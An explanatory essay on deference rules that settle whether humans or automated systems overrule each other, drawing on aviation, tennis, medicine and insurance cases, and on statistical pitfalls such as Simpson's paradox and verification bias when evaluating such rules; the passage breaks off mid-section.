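# When humans and automated systems should overrule each other, and how to test the rule when they handle different cases

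## The rules by which humans and machines overrule each other

People and automated systems now share many decisions that people once made alone. Judges setting bail consult a computed risk score, radiologists read scans that software has already sorted, and airline pilots fly with equipment that can issue instructions to climb or descend. When the person's conclusion about a case differs from the machine's, only one can take effect. To *override* (or *overrule*) is to replace the other's conclusion on a case with one's own. To *defer* is to leave the case to the other. A *deference rule* fixes in advance whose conclusion stands, based on facts available before the decision. Work on such rules comes from aviation, medicine, law and the military, and from machine learning, where it is called "learning to defer".

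Alexander Zverev was serving for the second set at the Madrid Open on 27 April 2025 when the electronic line-calling system called in a close shot by his opponent, Alejandro Davidovich Fokina. Zverev was sure it had gone wide. Clay keeps a mark, so he begged the umpire, Mohamed Lahyani, to come down and look at it. "When the system calls it good I cannot go down," Lahyani replied, according to The Nightly's *Alexander Zverev warned by chair umpire after taking photo*. He also admitted that he could not tell from the chair whether the ball was in, according to Pagliaro (2025) on the Tennis Now blog. Zverev photographed the mark with his phone and received a warning. He lost that game but, according to Reuters' *Tennis-The camera never lies* (2025), won the match.

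Nobody with authority ever checked whether the ball was in. The tournament had a clear rule that the machine prevails, but it learned nothing from the dispute about whether the rule is a good one. A season earlier, Lahyani would probably have inspected the mark. *Alexander Zverev warned for taking picture of ball mark* (2025) explains that most clay tournaments kept line judges and inspections of the mark until 2025, when the men's tour dropped line judges everywhere. Even then, practice varied. In Stuttgart, according to the WTA, an umpire inspected a mark after a player objected to an electronic call, and confirmed the call.

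### Five rules in use

The most familiar arrangement lets the human override the machine. Many American courts give judges a risk score, a statistical estimate of the chance that a defendant will miss a court date or commit a new offence if released. The judge may still release a high scorer or jail a low one. It is hard to establish whether overriding the score helps, because nobody sees how a jailed defendant would have behaved outside. Boeing's airliners work similarly. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes their limits as "soft", meaning that the system warns a pilot who is about to exceed them but lets the pilot carry on. IFALPA, the international federation of airline pilots' associations, wants all pilots to have instant override and ultimate authority.

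A formal right to override an automated system does not ensure that people can use it effectively. Two Boeing 737 Max airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019 after Boeing had added software, known as MCAS, that could push the nose down to prevent a stall. Kahn and colleagues write that pilots could override it, but that Boeing had communicated the change poorly. *The Challenge of Regulation in an Age of Advanced Automation*, which the British government published in 2019, goes further and concludes from the crashes that a human in the cockpit cannot always override the automation. Having final authority also does not help people who misread the system. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. The ship's AEGIS air-defence system had correctly registered a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported a descending military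 one.

The reverse arrangement lets the machine override the human. Live line calling in tennis works this way; ITF's *ELC Evaluation Procedures* (2026) define a live system as one that calls every "out" ball almost at once. Airbus, unlike Boeing, sets "hard" limits that the pilot's controls cannot exceed. A stark example is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on F-16 fighters. Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery* describes a student pilot who blacked out in a turn of more than 8 g and fell from an altitude of over three miles to under 4,400 feet while his instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover. The aircraft then rolled itself upright and climbed.

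Auto GCAS continuously projects the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground, the system prompts the pilot. If the pilot does nothing, it flies a fixed manoeuvre (wings level, then a 5 g pull) and hands control back. Its designers ranked preventing collisions third, behind doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. Because of that order, the system does not intervene in low-level flying or combat manoeuvres until the final moment. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft since late 2014, and notes that the pilot can still override it. That count dates from about 2019. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reports that Israel will fit the system to its F-16s and repeats the count as a minimum.

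In an essay on settling disagreements between people and machines, the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton suggests three conditions for giving a machine this much authority: harm comes quickly, the person may be impaired, and a mistaken human would do far more damage than a mistaken machine. All three hold when a pilot is unconscious in a dive. Because none holds for a tennis umpire, the case for giving the machine authority in tennis has to rest on accuracy and on treating both players alike, which is roughly the argument Lahyani gave Zverev.

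Under a confidence threshold, the machine decides most cases and hands the ones it is least sure of to a person. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues, 2025) uses the running example of an online platform where software removes hate speech and sends only the doubtful posts to moderators. The software scores how unsure it is about each post, and posts that score above a cut-off go to a moderator. The platform can try many cut-offs on past cases and keep the one that gives the most accurate decisions, or it can base the cut-off on staffing. If moderators can read a tenth of all posts, it sets the cut-off so that a tenth of posts score above it. Low confidence means that the machine is likely to be wrong, but a person may not do any better. Better methods therefore estimate whether the person is more likely than the machine to be right on each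 case.

Some organisations bring in a third party to break ties between humans and machines. Debevoise & Plimpton describe a procedure for mammograms, taken from a study in *The Lancet*, that combines a threshold with a tie-break. Software sorts the scans into confidently normal, uncertain and confidently cancerous. A radiologist who knows the software's rating checks the normal ones. Another radiologist reads the rest without knowing whether the software rated each scan uncertain or confidently cancerous. If that radiologist sees nothing wrong in a scan rated confidently cancerous, a "safety net" triggers a second reading, by the same radiologist or a different one, and that reading is final.

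The last arrangement gives each side a veto. An action goes ahead only if both agree, so every disagreement ends in the same default. The American army's Patriot missile system comes close to this in its semi-automatic mode, in which the software picks out threatening targets and a soldier must confirm before anything fires. (In the fully automatic mode, the system fires by itself and a human can only halt it.) The check depends on the two sides judging independently. In 2003 Patriot batteries were involved in three friendly-fire incidents in Iraq. In some of them, Kahn and colleagues report, the system was in semi-automatic mode and a human confirmed a target that the machine had misidentified. The crews had been trained to trust the system. In a milder medical version, a doctor and a program each examine a mole and either can send it for biopsy, so each holds a veto over doing nothing.

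### When no rule settles the conflict

Aircraft collision warnings show the danger of not settling whether the human or the machine overrules the other. Airliners carry a Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS; regulators use the general name ACAS), which tracks nearby aircraft and alerts the crew if one may come too close. If the danger persists, it issues a *resolution advisory*, an order to climb or descend. The units on the two aircraft coordinate so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend. Human controllers on the ground also assign heights, and in 2002 they had no automatic way of learning what TCAS had advised.

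On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev with 69 people aboard and a Boeing 757 freighter with a crew of two were approaching each other at 36,000 feet near Überlingen, in southern Germany. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident investigation bureau BFU, reconstructs the final minute. The controller in Zurich was working alone at two workstations and noticed the conflict late. Forty-three seconds before the collision, he began instructing the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, while the Tupolev's pilot was already pushing the nose down, the onboard collision avoidance system, TCAS, advised the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Tupolev's copilot pointed out that the advisory was to climb. The pilot in command answered, "He is guiding us down," meaning the controller, who then repeated the instruction. The Boeing's crew followed their own advisory.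 The aircraft collided while both were descending, and all 71 people died.

The aircraft collided because one crew followed the controller while the other followed TCAS. Either instruction alone would probably have prevented the collision. The controller gave his too late to preserve the required distance, but the BFU concluded that it would still have averted the collision if TCAS had not reacted. TCAS had advised manoeuvres that would have separated the aircraft.

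The Tupolev crew's documents gave conflicting guidance. Their operations manual described air traffic control as the main condition of avoiding collisions and called the response to a climb advisory a "recommendation", yet it also prohibited any manoeuvre against an advisory. The equipment maker's guide described TCAS as a backup to air traffic control. The procedures of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) left pilots free to use their best judgement. Albright (2012), in *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*, writes that American rules already put TCAS first, and for that reason he thinks it unfair to blame the Russian pilots. He also points to a warning seventeen months earlier, when two Japan Airlines aircraft carrying 677 people nearly collided in much the same way.

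Three months after the accident, the German investigators asked ICAO to require pilots to follow resolution advisories whatever the controller said. The European rule now requires this. The British text, UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, requires pilots to follow the advisory even if it conflicts with the controller's instructions, and forbids them to manoeuvre in the opposite direction. Once told of the advisory, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the crew reports that the conflict is over. The rule makes one exception, for cases where following the advisory would endanger the aircraft.

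The machine overrules the controller only once it issues a resolution advisory. *ACAS Bulletin 22*, from the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, states that pilots must comply with the controller until then. EUROCONTROL wrote it because crews had begun manoeuvring on their own after only a traffic alert. The crew can tell at any instant whether an advisory is in force, and therefore which instruction to follow. Even with a clear rule, some crews have disregarded advisories. Learmount describes a later near miss in which a Boeing 767 crew followed a controller's instruction to climb against an advisory to descend, and passed an Airbus with 400 feet of vertical separation. *SIB 2013-11R1*, a bulletin from the European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA, warns that some crews read their manuals as permission to disregard an advisory because of what they can see out of the window.

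### Terms and notation

A *verdict* is a decider's answer on a case, such as in or out, release or detain, cancer or benign. The *outcome* is the fact that makes the verdict right or wrong, such as where the ball landed or what the biopsy shows. An *error* is a verdict that does not match the outcome. Yes-or-no questions have two kinds of error, the false alarm (a benign mole sent for biopsy) and the miss (a patient with cancer sent home), and these are seldom equally harmful. The *loss* is a number that measures this harm, with zero for a correct verdict and, say, 1 for a false alarm and 50 for a miss.

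A *stratum* is a group of cases that share features people can observe before anyone decides, such as moles on patients over sixty with a family history of melanoma. The *task mix* is the share of each stratum among the cases a decider handles.

The notation follows Palomba and colleagues. Write *x* for the facts available about a case before the decision and *y* for its outcome. The machine's verdict is *f(x)* and the human's is *h(x)*, although the human may also know things that are missing from *x*. The deference rule is a function *g(x)* with two values. If *g(x)* = 0 the machine's verdict stands, and if *g(x)* = 1 the human's does. With ℓ for the loss, the expected loss of the combined system is

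L(g) = E[ (1 − g(x)) · ℓ(f(x), y) + g(x) · ℓ(h(x), y) ]

where E means the average over all the cases that the system will meet. For each case exactly one of the two terms is switched on. Palomba and colleagues allow the human and the machine separate loss functions, which lets an organisation charge for the human's time.

Most of the rules above fit this form. Madrid's rule set *g(x)* = 0 for every ball. The collision rule, with the controller as the human, sets *g(x)* = 1 until an advisory appears and 0 after that. A judge who makes the final decision in every case corresponds to *g(x)* = 1 throughout, though *h* is then the verdict of someone who has seen the machine's answer and may have shifted towards it. Vetoes fit as well, because *f(x)* is computed from *x*, so *g(x)* can depend on it. Under "biopsy if either says cancer", the machine's verdict stands when it is "cancer" and the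 human's stands otherwise. Only the tie-break needs a third verdict, which applies when the first two differ.

### Why only disagreements count

Suppose an organisation lets its machine decide everything and considers passing some cases to people. Subtracting the machine's loss from that of the combined system leaves

L(g) − L(machine alone) = E[ g(x) · (ℓ(h(x), y) − ℓ(f(x), y)) ]

Wherever the human and the machine give the same verdict, the bracket is zero, and it makes no difference who decides. Everything a rule gains or loses comes from *disagreement cases*, those on which the verdicts differ. Palomba and colleagues prove the matching result for accuracy, case by case: handing a case to the human gains one correct answer if the human is right and the machine wrong, costs one in the opposite situation, and otherwise changes nothing. (If human review has a price, the organisation pays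 it on agreed cases too, and gets nothing back.)

A rule for choosing between the human's decision and the machine's can affect the outcome only when the two disagree. If they disagree on 5% of cases, the rule's error rate can differ from that of either one alone by at most five percentage points.

### Why average accuracy cannot choose the rule

Giving authority to whichever decider is right more often can fail simply because some errors do more harm than others. In an invented example, a dermatologist and a program examine the same 1,000 moles, of which 100 are cancerous. Each is right 90% of the time, missing 10 cancers and flagging 90 benign moles. Suppose they never err on the same mole, which is the most favourable assumption for combining them. They then disagree on 200 moles. A missed cancer counts as 50 units of harm and an unneeded biopsy as 1.

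| Rule | Missed cancers | Unneeded biopsies | Accuracy | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either one decides alone | 10 | 90 | 90% | 590 |
| Biopsy only if both say cancer | 20 | 0 | 98% | 1,000 |
| Biopsy if either says cancer | 0 | 180 | 82% | 180 |

The most accurate rule has the highest loss, and the least accurate has the lowest. Debevoise & Plimpton make the same point about moles without the arithmetic. They add that it does not carry over directly to mammograms, because a breast biopsy is more invasive and painful than shaving off a mole, so false alarms do more harm. The two 90% accuracy figures are also not enough to tell whether a rule could help. If the dermatologist and the program had erred on the same 100 moles, each would still have been 90% accurate, but no rule could have improved on either of them.

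Average accuracy can mislead even when all errors are equally serious, because it doesn't show which cases each decider gets wrong. Suppose a human and a machine judge the same 1,000 cases, 800 routine and 200 unusual. The machine makes 8 errors on the routine cases and 52 on the unusual ones, while the human makes 60 and 40. The machine is right 94% of the time overall and the human 90%, so going by the average, the machine should decide every case. But a rule that sends the unusual cases to the human makes only 8 + 40 = 48 errors, and is right 95.2% of the time. Researchers call it *complementarity* when a human and a machine together do better than either does alone. Auto GCAS is an extreme example. It has authority only in the seconds when the pilot is no longer the better decider, and its record in those seconds wouldn't justify giving it control of the whole flight.

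The calculation required the human's and the machine's errors on the same cases within each stratum. Few organisations have these figures, because humans and machines usually handle different cases.

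## Why comparing track records over time misleads

An organisation that lacks figures comparing humans and the automated system on the same cases usually still has a history of their decisions. The obvious way to use it is to let each overrule the other, count how often each turns out to be wrong, and after a year give the final say to the one with the lower error rate.

The plan doesn't require anyone to understand how the machine works, it uses decisions that the organisation makes anyway, and it lets a decider that has lost authority regain it by improving. The count would correctly identify which decider errs less often if both judged the same cases, every outcome came to light and neither decider changed. But many of the rules already described give them different cases. A confidence threshold sends people the cases on which the machine is least sure, so the better the threshold works,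 the worse the people's record will look beside the machine's.

### How the machine wins on the totals

In this invented example, an office decides 15,000 applications a year, 10,000 of them routine and 5,000 unusual. All errors do equal harm. The machine handles most of the routine applications, and the human (in practice a team) handles most of the unusual ones.

| | Machine: cases | Machine: errors | Human: cases | Human: errors |
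|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 9,000 | 180 (2%) | 1,000 | 40 (4%) |
| Unusual | 1,000 | 200 (20%) | 4,000 | 600 (15%) |
| All | 10,000 | 380 (3.8%) | 5,000 | 640 (12.8%) |

The machine's overall record is 9 percentage points better. That gap is more than 17 times its standard error (the typical size of a chance fluctuation), so luck cannot explain it. Another year of data would only make the office more confident in the same conclusion.

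Suppose the office acts on it and lets the machine decide everything. If the error rates within each stratum stay the same, the year's results change as follows.

| Who decides | Errors in 15,000 cases | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Present division of work | 1,020 | 6.8% |
| Machine decides everything | 1,200 | 8.0% |
| Human decides everything | 1,150 | 7.7% |
| Machine decides routine cases, human decides unusual ones | 950 | 6.3% |

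Promoting the winner produces the worst result of the four. The calculation assumes that the machine would do as well on the human's unusual cases as it did on its own unusual cases. If the machine had kept the easiest unusual cases, it would do worse than 20% on the rest, and the result of promoting it would be even worse than the table shows.

### Splitting the gap into task mix and skill

The 9-point gap combines a difference in the cases with a difference in how well the two deciders handle them, and simple arithmetic separates the two. Write *w* for the share of a decider's cases that fall in a stratum and *e* for that decider's error rate there, with subscripts H for the human and M for the machine. Each overall error rate *E* is the sum of *w* × *e* over the strata. The difference between the two overall rates is then exactly

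E_H − E_M = Σ (w_H − w_M) · (e_H + e_M)/2 + Σ (e_H − e_M) · (w_H + w_M)/2

where Σ means adding up over the strata. The left-hand sum is the part due to task mix. It takes the difference in shares and weights it by the average of the two error rates. The right-hand sum is the part due to skill, and it weights the difference in error rates by the average of the two shares. Demographers know this as the Kitagawa decomposition, and use it to compare, for instance, the death rates of a young country and an old one.

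In the office, routine cases are 90% of the machine's work and 20% of the human's, and their average error rate is 3%, so they contribute (0.20 − 0.90) × 3 = −2.10 points to the mix part. Unusual cases have an average error rate of 17.5% and contribute (0.80 − 0.10) × 17.5 = +12.25 points. Together, they bring the mix part to +10.15 points, which is more than the whole gap.

The human's error rate is 2 points higher than the machine's on routine cases, which make up 55% of cases on average, and 5 points lower on unusual cases, which make up the other 45%. The difference due to skill is therefore 2 × 0.55 − 5 × 0.45 = −1.15 points. If both had handled this mix of cases, the human's error rate would have been 8.95% and the machine's 10.1%.

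The −1.15 depends on the mix of cases used for the comparison. On the machine's own cases, a tenth of which are unusual, the human would have erred 5.1% of the time, compared with the machine's 3.8%. On the human's cases, the machine would have erred 16.4% of the time, compared with the human's 12.8%. The two have equal error rates when two in seven cases are unusual. Any claim that one decider is better overall therefore has to specify the mix of cases. Statisticians call recomputing both rates on one common mix *standardisation*.

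### Simpson's paradox

If we change the example so that the human errs on only 1% of routine cases, the human beats the machine on both routine cases (1% against 2%) and unusual ones (15% against 20%). Yet the human makes 610 errors in 5,000 cases, an overall error rate of 12.2%, more than three times the machine's, which is still 3.8%. This is *Simpson's paradox*, named after the British statistician Edward Simpson, who described it in 1951. A comparison that comes out the same way in every group can reverse when the groups are combined.

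A decider's overall error rate is the average of its error rates on each kind of case, weighted by how much of its workload each kind makes up. Routine cases are nine-tenths of the machine's workload, so its overall rate is near 2%, while unusual cases are four-fifths of the human's, so the human's overall rate is near 15%. The reversal can happen only if some cases are harder than others and the two deciders handle them in different proportions. If the proportions were identical, whoever did better in each group would also do better overall.

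The original version of the example, with the human at 4% on routine cases, is not a full Simpson's paradox, because each decider is better at one kind of case. It is more useful for choosing a deference rule because the office gains by dividing the work, whereas under the full paradox the human should decide every case.

Splitting cases into two groups does not guarantee a fair comparison either. The unusual applications that reach the human may be harder than the unusual ones that stay with the machine. If so, the same distortion affects the "unusual" row, and a finer grouping could change the result again.

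### What changes while the record builds up

A longer record contains more cases, but the mix of tasks is also more likely to change over that time. Suppose the office has adopted the best of its four arrangements, in which the machine decides routine cases and the human decides unusual ones. When a third of applications are unusual, the error rate is 2/3 × 2% + 1/3 × 15% = 6.33%. If a change in the law brings in more complicated applications and the unusual share rises to a half, the error rate becomes 8.5%. The error rate has risen by about a third, although neither the machine nor the human has become worse at deciding either kind of case. A manager comparing the two years might well scrap the rule, even though its error rate on the new mix is still lower than that of the machine alone (11%) or the human alone (9.5%).

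Drift can also hide an improvement. Suppose an upgrade cuts the machine's error rate on unusual cases from 20% to 15%, while its error rate on other cases stays at 2%. Staff respond by giving it more unusual cases, which grow from 10% to 20% of its work. The machine's overall error rate then rises from 3.8% to 4.6%, even though the machine has improved, because more of its cases are now unusual ones.

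Upgrades also make track records misleading, because a record that spans several versions of a machine doesn't show the error rate of any one version. Suppose a machine gets 20% of unusual cases wrong for nine months, and then a new version gets 10% wrong. If 1,000 such cases are spread evenly over the year, the old version makes 150 errors and the new one makes 25, for a combined error rate of 17.5%. The human's rate is 15%, so the office keeps giving unusual cases to the human, even though the current version would make a third fewer errors than the human. Discarding the old data helps, but it leaves only 250 cases, enough to show that the new version's true error rate is probably between 6% and 14%. If the supplier updates the machine every few weeks, no version may ever handle enough cases for its record to be useful.

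### A current figure: agents at OpenAI

The mix of tasks is especially hard to determine when people choose case by case what to hand over. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) gives success rates for the company's coding agents, AI programs that carry out computer work in many steps. From March to October, the estimated share of tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that would take four to eight hours.

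This shows a doubling of the agents' ability only if researchers handed over the same kinds of tasks in both months. Sorting tasks by length holds one feature roughly steady, but success also varies greatly with the kind of work. OpenAI puts success at 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. The news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) adds 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building the environments in which models train. For broader categories, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives 69% for communication and 43% for building research infrastructure.

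OpenAI did not hold the mix of tasks fixed. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), the company warned that part of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate. Its earlier report from September, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), describes such changes. Between January and August, agents did more of every kind of research work, with notable growth in technical help and monitoring runs, the two kinds with the highest success rates in the November figures. If these also made up a larger share of the two-to-four-hour tasks in October than in March, that alone would have raised the average success rate. But the September report also found that researchers were delegating higher-level and longer tasks, which would tend to lower the average. The published figures do not show which effect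 was larger.

They do allow a rough check on how much of the rise the change in mix could explain. Monitoring succeeds 54 points more often than writing serving code. If 10% of all tasks moved from serving code to monitoring, the overall success rate would rise by 5.4 points without any improvement in the agents. To produce the full rise of 23 points, about 43% of all tasks would have had to move, even though these two task types have the lowest and highest success rates. So large a shift in seven months seems unlikely. Scores also rose on tests with fixed questions, where researchers' choices play no part. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports that OpenAI's models have been gaining 16.4 points a year on the company's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks. The agents almost certainly improved,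 but the 23-point rise doesn't measure by how much.

The comparison also depends on how OpenAI judged success. In the September report, an AI classifier judged whether each task succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, notes that the November report used an updated method, so joining the two reports into one trend would be risky. Naam also points out that researchers sometimes give agents ambiguous or impossible tasks, on which nobody could succeed. Success rates for each kind of task in both March and October would largely settle how much the mix of tasks affected the overall rate.

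Even those would not show whether a researcher or an agent should do a given task. The figures leave out tasks that researchers kept for themselves, and OpenAI reports its success rates without human rates on the same tasks.

### Override rates are not error rates

When outcomes are slow or expensive to establish, organisations often count something easier, such as how often staff override the machine. A high override rate may mean that the machine is poor or that the staff distrust it. In the earlier example, the machine gets 200 of its 1,000 unusual cases wrong. If its verdicts are yes-or-no, a 20% override rate would remove every error if staff overrode exactly the 200 wrong verdicts, but would double the errors to 400 if they overrode 200 correct ones.

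Low override rates are no easier to interpret, because management can order staff to keep them low. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, internal documents from the American company naviHealth set a 2023 target of keeping patients' rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length its algorithm projected. Staff who missed the target risked discipline. Under such a rule, close agreement between staff and the algorithm would be poor evidence that the algorithm was right.

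### The nine in ten denials that insurers reversed

A lawsuit involving the same company, NaviHealth, has made an appeal statistic famous. NaviHealth belongs to UnitedHealth Group, whose insurance arm is the largest health insurer in the United States. NaviHealth's algorithm, nH Predict, estimates how many days of care a patient should need by comparing the patient with a database of about six million others. In *Class Action Complaint* (2023), the estates of two patients allege that the insurer used nH Predict to override doctors while knowing that it had a "90% error rate", and relied on only about 0.2% of policyholders appealing.

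The insurer rejects this, saying that medical directors make the coverage decisions and that the tool only helps staff and families plan care, according to the Minnesota Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances in federal* (2025). In February 2025 a judge let two breach-of-contract claims go forward and found that federal law displaced most of the others.

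HEALTH CARE un-covered explains that the 90% is the share of *appealed* denials that were reversed. If patients appeal 0.2% of 100,000 denials, that makes 200 appeals. If nine in ten succeed, 180 denials turn out to have been wrong, but nobody has re-examined the other 99,800. On these figures alone, the share of denials that were wrong could be anything from 0.18% to 99.98%.

Two invented insurers show how little the appeals narrow this down.

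| | Insurer A | Insurer B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong denials, out of 100,000 | 90,000 | 10,000 |
| Appeals against wrong denials | 180 | 180 |
| Appeals against correct denials | 20 | 20 |
| Share of appeals that succeed | 90% | 90% |
| Share of all denials that were wrong | 90% | 10% |

At insurer A, patients appeal at the same rate whether or not the denial was correct, so the appeals are a fair sample. At insurer B, a wrongly denied patient is 81 times as likely to appeal as a correctly denied one, perhaps because doctors encourage only strong appeals. The general relation is

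odds that an appeal succeeds = odds that a denial is wrong × (appeal rate among wrong denials ÷ appeal rate among correct denials)

provided that appeals always reach the right answer. For a reversal rate to equal the error rate among denials, the ratio in brackets has to be 1. Sick and elderly patients may well appeal according to their stamina and family support more than the merits of their case, which would bring the ratio closer to 1. But someone would have to measure it.

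More appeals narrow the range only slightly. In 2023, private Medicare plans, which cover older Americans in place of the government's own scheme, denied 3.2 million requests. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that patients appealed about 12% of those denials and won more than 80% of the appeals. If they won exactly 80%, between 9.6% and 97.6% of all the denials were wrong.

Differences in task mix also distort comparisons of reversal rates between insurers. *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024*, from the American health policy organisation KFF, covers plans that people buy on the public insurance marketplaces. Customers appealed fewer than 1% of denied claims, and insurers upheld 66% of the appealed denials. Only 5% of all marketplace denials were for lack of medical necessity, the question at issue in the nH Predict case, so the 66% figure doesn't show that these insurers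 decide more carefully than the Medicare plans.

An error rate for the whole system would also have to count wrong approvals, which patients do not appeal. A reversal also does not show who made the mistake. If a medical director signed a denial after seeing the algorithm's estimate, the reversal counts against both. The denial may even have been correct on the facts available at the time, since an appeal can bring in new medical records. *The AIgorithm That Said No*, published by the American advocacy group ACSH, acknowledges that reversal rates do not translate directly into error rates, and notes that no public statistics exist on nH Predict's accuracy. A reversal rate of 90% is still a strong reason to investigate. Independent reviewers could estimate how many denials were wrong by re-examining a random sample of all denials, appealed or not.

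### When overriding prevents learning

In all these examples, the observer compared groups of cases that were not alike. But even when a human and a machine judge exactly the same cases and the machine never changes, a decider can fail to learn which of them is better. *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (de Véricourt and Gurkan, 2023) proves this for a mathematical model of a person who supervises a machine.

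In a hypothetical case, a doctor decides which patients to biopsy. For each patient, the doctor judges whether to suspect cancer, and a machine gives its own yes-or-no answer. The doctor knows their own accuracy but not whether the machine is the better or worse of two possible types. When they disagree, the doctor should always follow the better type and always overrule the worse. The doctor starts with a belief about which type the machine is, orders a biopsy whenever cancer seems likely enough to justify one, and revises the belief as results come in.

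The doctor finds out whether the machine was right only if the patient has a biopsy. If the doctor sends the patient home, the doctor's belief about the machine doesn't change. *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* calls this *verification bias*. It is a form of the selective labels problem, in which a decision determines whether anyone sees the outcome. The doctor never orders a biopsy just to test the machine, because the stakes are high and the current patient comes first.

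The doctor follows the machine in every disagreement when trust in it is high, and overrules it in every disagreement when trust is low. At intermediate levels of trust, the doctor orders a biopsy either only when both flag cancer or whenever at least one does, depending on how harmful each kind of error is. These are the two veto rules from the mole example, except that here the doctor starts or stops using them as trust changes.

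An example with invented numbers shows how trust can go wrong. Suppose the better type of machine catches 90% of cancers and wrongly flags 10% of healthy patients, while the worse type catches 60% and wrongly flags 30%. The doctor catches 80% and wrongly flags 20%. Suppose also that one patient in ten has cancer and that the machine is the better type. While the doctor trusts it, 1,000 patients have 180 biopsies, of which 90 find cancer and 90 find nothing.

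Each cancer found multiplies by 1.5 the odds that the machine is the better type, because the better type flags 90% of cancers and the worse type flags 60%. Each needless biopsy divides the odds by three, because the better type flags 10% of healthy patients and the worse type flags 30%. One of each therefore halves the odds, and after a few dozen biopsies the doctor no longer trusts an excellent machine.

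The doctor now orders biopsies based on their own suspicions. Of the next 1,000 patients, 180 healthy ones have a biopsy because the doctor suspected cancer, and the results now show that the machine had correctly cleared 162 of them. The doctor regains trust in the machine and follows it again, until its false alarms reduce that trust once more. de Véricourt and Gurkan prove that this cycle never ends when the machine is better and the condition is rare enough. With the numbers above, the condition is rare enough if no more than about 23% of patients have cancer.

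If the condition is common, the doctor may settle on a bad machine. Suppose 700 of 1,000 patients have the disease and the machine is the worse type. A doctor who follows it sees 420 correct alarms and 90 false ones, and trusts it increasingly. The other 280 sick patients go home without a biopsy, so the doctor never learns that the machine missed them. A doctor who starts out relying on their own judgement is likely to discover the misses and reject the machine. Which outcome occurs is partly luck. With these numbers, the risk exists whenever more than about 58% of patients are ill.

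A doctor can settle on the wrong rule even when the best policy is to combine the doctor's judgment with the machine's. De Véricourt and Gurkan analyse a version in which the doctor is unsure whether to act only when both suspect the condition or when either does. If acting on either suspicion is correct but the condition is rare enough, the doctor is certain to end up requiring both.

Doctors in this model repeatedly overrule a good machine even though they have no prejudice against it. Researchers often attribute such behaviour to *algorithm aversion*, a distrust of machines, but *Machines can make better decisions than humans, but how do we know* (2023) reports the two management scientists' view that the working context alone can produce it. Adding distrust to the model has mixed effects. A doctor who gives moderate extra weight to their own judgement makes the same kinds of learning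 failure as before. One who gives enough extra weight to the machine's visible mistakes will reliably reject a bad machine, but may also permanently reject a good one.

This work is theoretical, and de Véricourt and Gurkan did not test it on real doctors. The results also depend on the doctor ignoring the information in unverified cases. In the cancer example, the better machine flags 180 of every 1,000 patients and the worse one flags 330, so counting alarms would help the doctor tell which one is in use. The proofs show that a doctor eventually learns which type the machine is by drawing the right inference from its advice on every patient, including those sent home, or by finding out what was wrong with every patient, whatever anyone decided.

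## Grouping comparable cases and recording both verdicts

The office that gave its machine more authority made a mistake because the machine and the human had judged different applications. A *stratified evaluation* avoids this by comparing the two within groups of similar cases before calculating an overall figure. It has five steps, and their order matters.

1. Fix the strata. Before looking at any results, the office writes down its groups, using only features that it knows before anyone decides.
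2. Collect both verdicts on the same cases. Where the machine has authority, a person also records a verdict, and where the person has authority, the machine does. A verdict that the office records for comparison but does not act on is a *shadow verdict*.
3. Count the disagreement cases in each stratum.
4. Establish the outcomes, and compare the two error rates within each stratum.
5. Standardise. Multiply each error rate by that stratum's share of the cases the rule will govern, and add up the results.

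Shadow verdicts are useful only if people and the machine reach them independently, so people should record theirs before they see the machine's. Ideally they also don't know which of their verdicts will take effect, since they may take less care over the others. The machine can usually judge every case. When people don't have time to do the same, a random sample from each stratum is enough, with a larger fraction taken from the rarer strata.

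Suppose the office does this for 1,500 new applications, in the same two-to-one mix as its yearly workload, and can establish the right answer for each one.

| | Routine | Unusual |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 950 | 375 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 50 |
| Only the machine wrong | 10 | 50 |
| Only the human wrong | 30 | 25 |
| Total | 1,000 | 500 |

The error rates in each stratum match the office's old records, so standardising them to the full workload gives the same overall rates as before: 8.0% for the machine, 7.67% for the human and 6.33% if each takes the kind of case it handles better.

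The overall rates are close because the machine's advantage on routine applications and the human's advantage on unusual ones nearly cancel out. Of the 115 applications on which the verdicts differ, the machine is right on 55 and the human on 60. The machine is right on 30 of the 40 routine disagreements, and the human is right on 50 of the 75 unusual ones. If the two were equally good, splits this uneven would each occur less than one time in a hundred. Both are wrong on 60 applications, so no rule for choosing between their verdicts can get the error rate below 4%.

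### How many cases a comparison needs

Having both deciders judge the same cases, known as a *paired comparison*, also saves a great deal of work. Suppose the office wants to confirm that the machine errs on 20% of unusual cases and the human on 15%. It wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real (the *power*), and at most a 5% chance of a false finding if it is not (the *level*). The number of cases it needs is roughly

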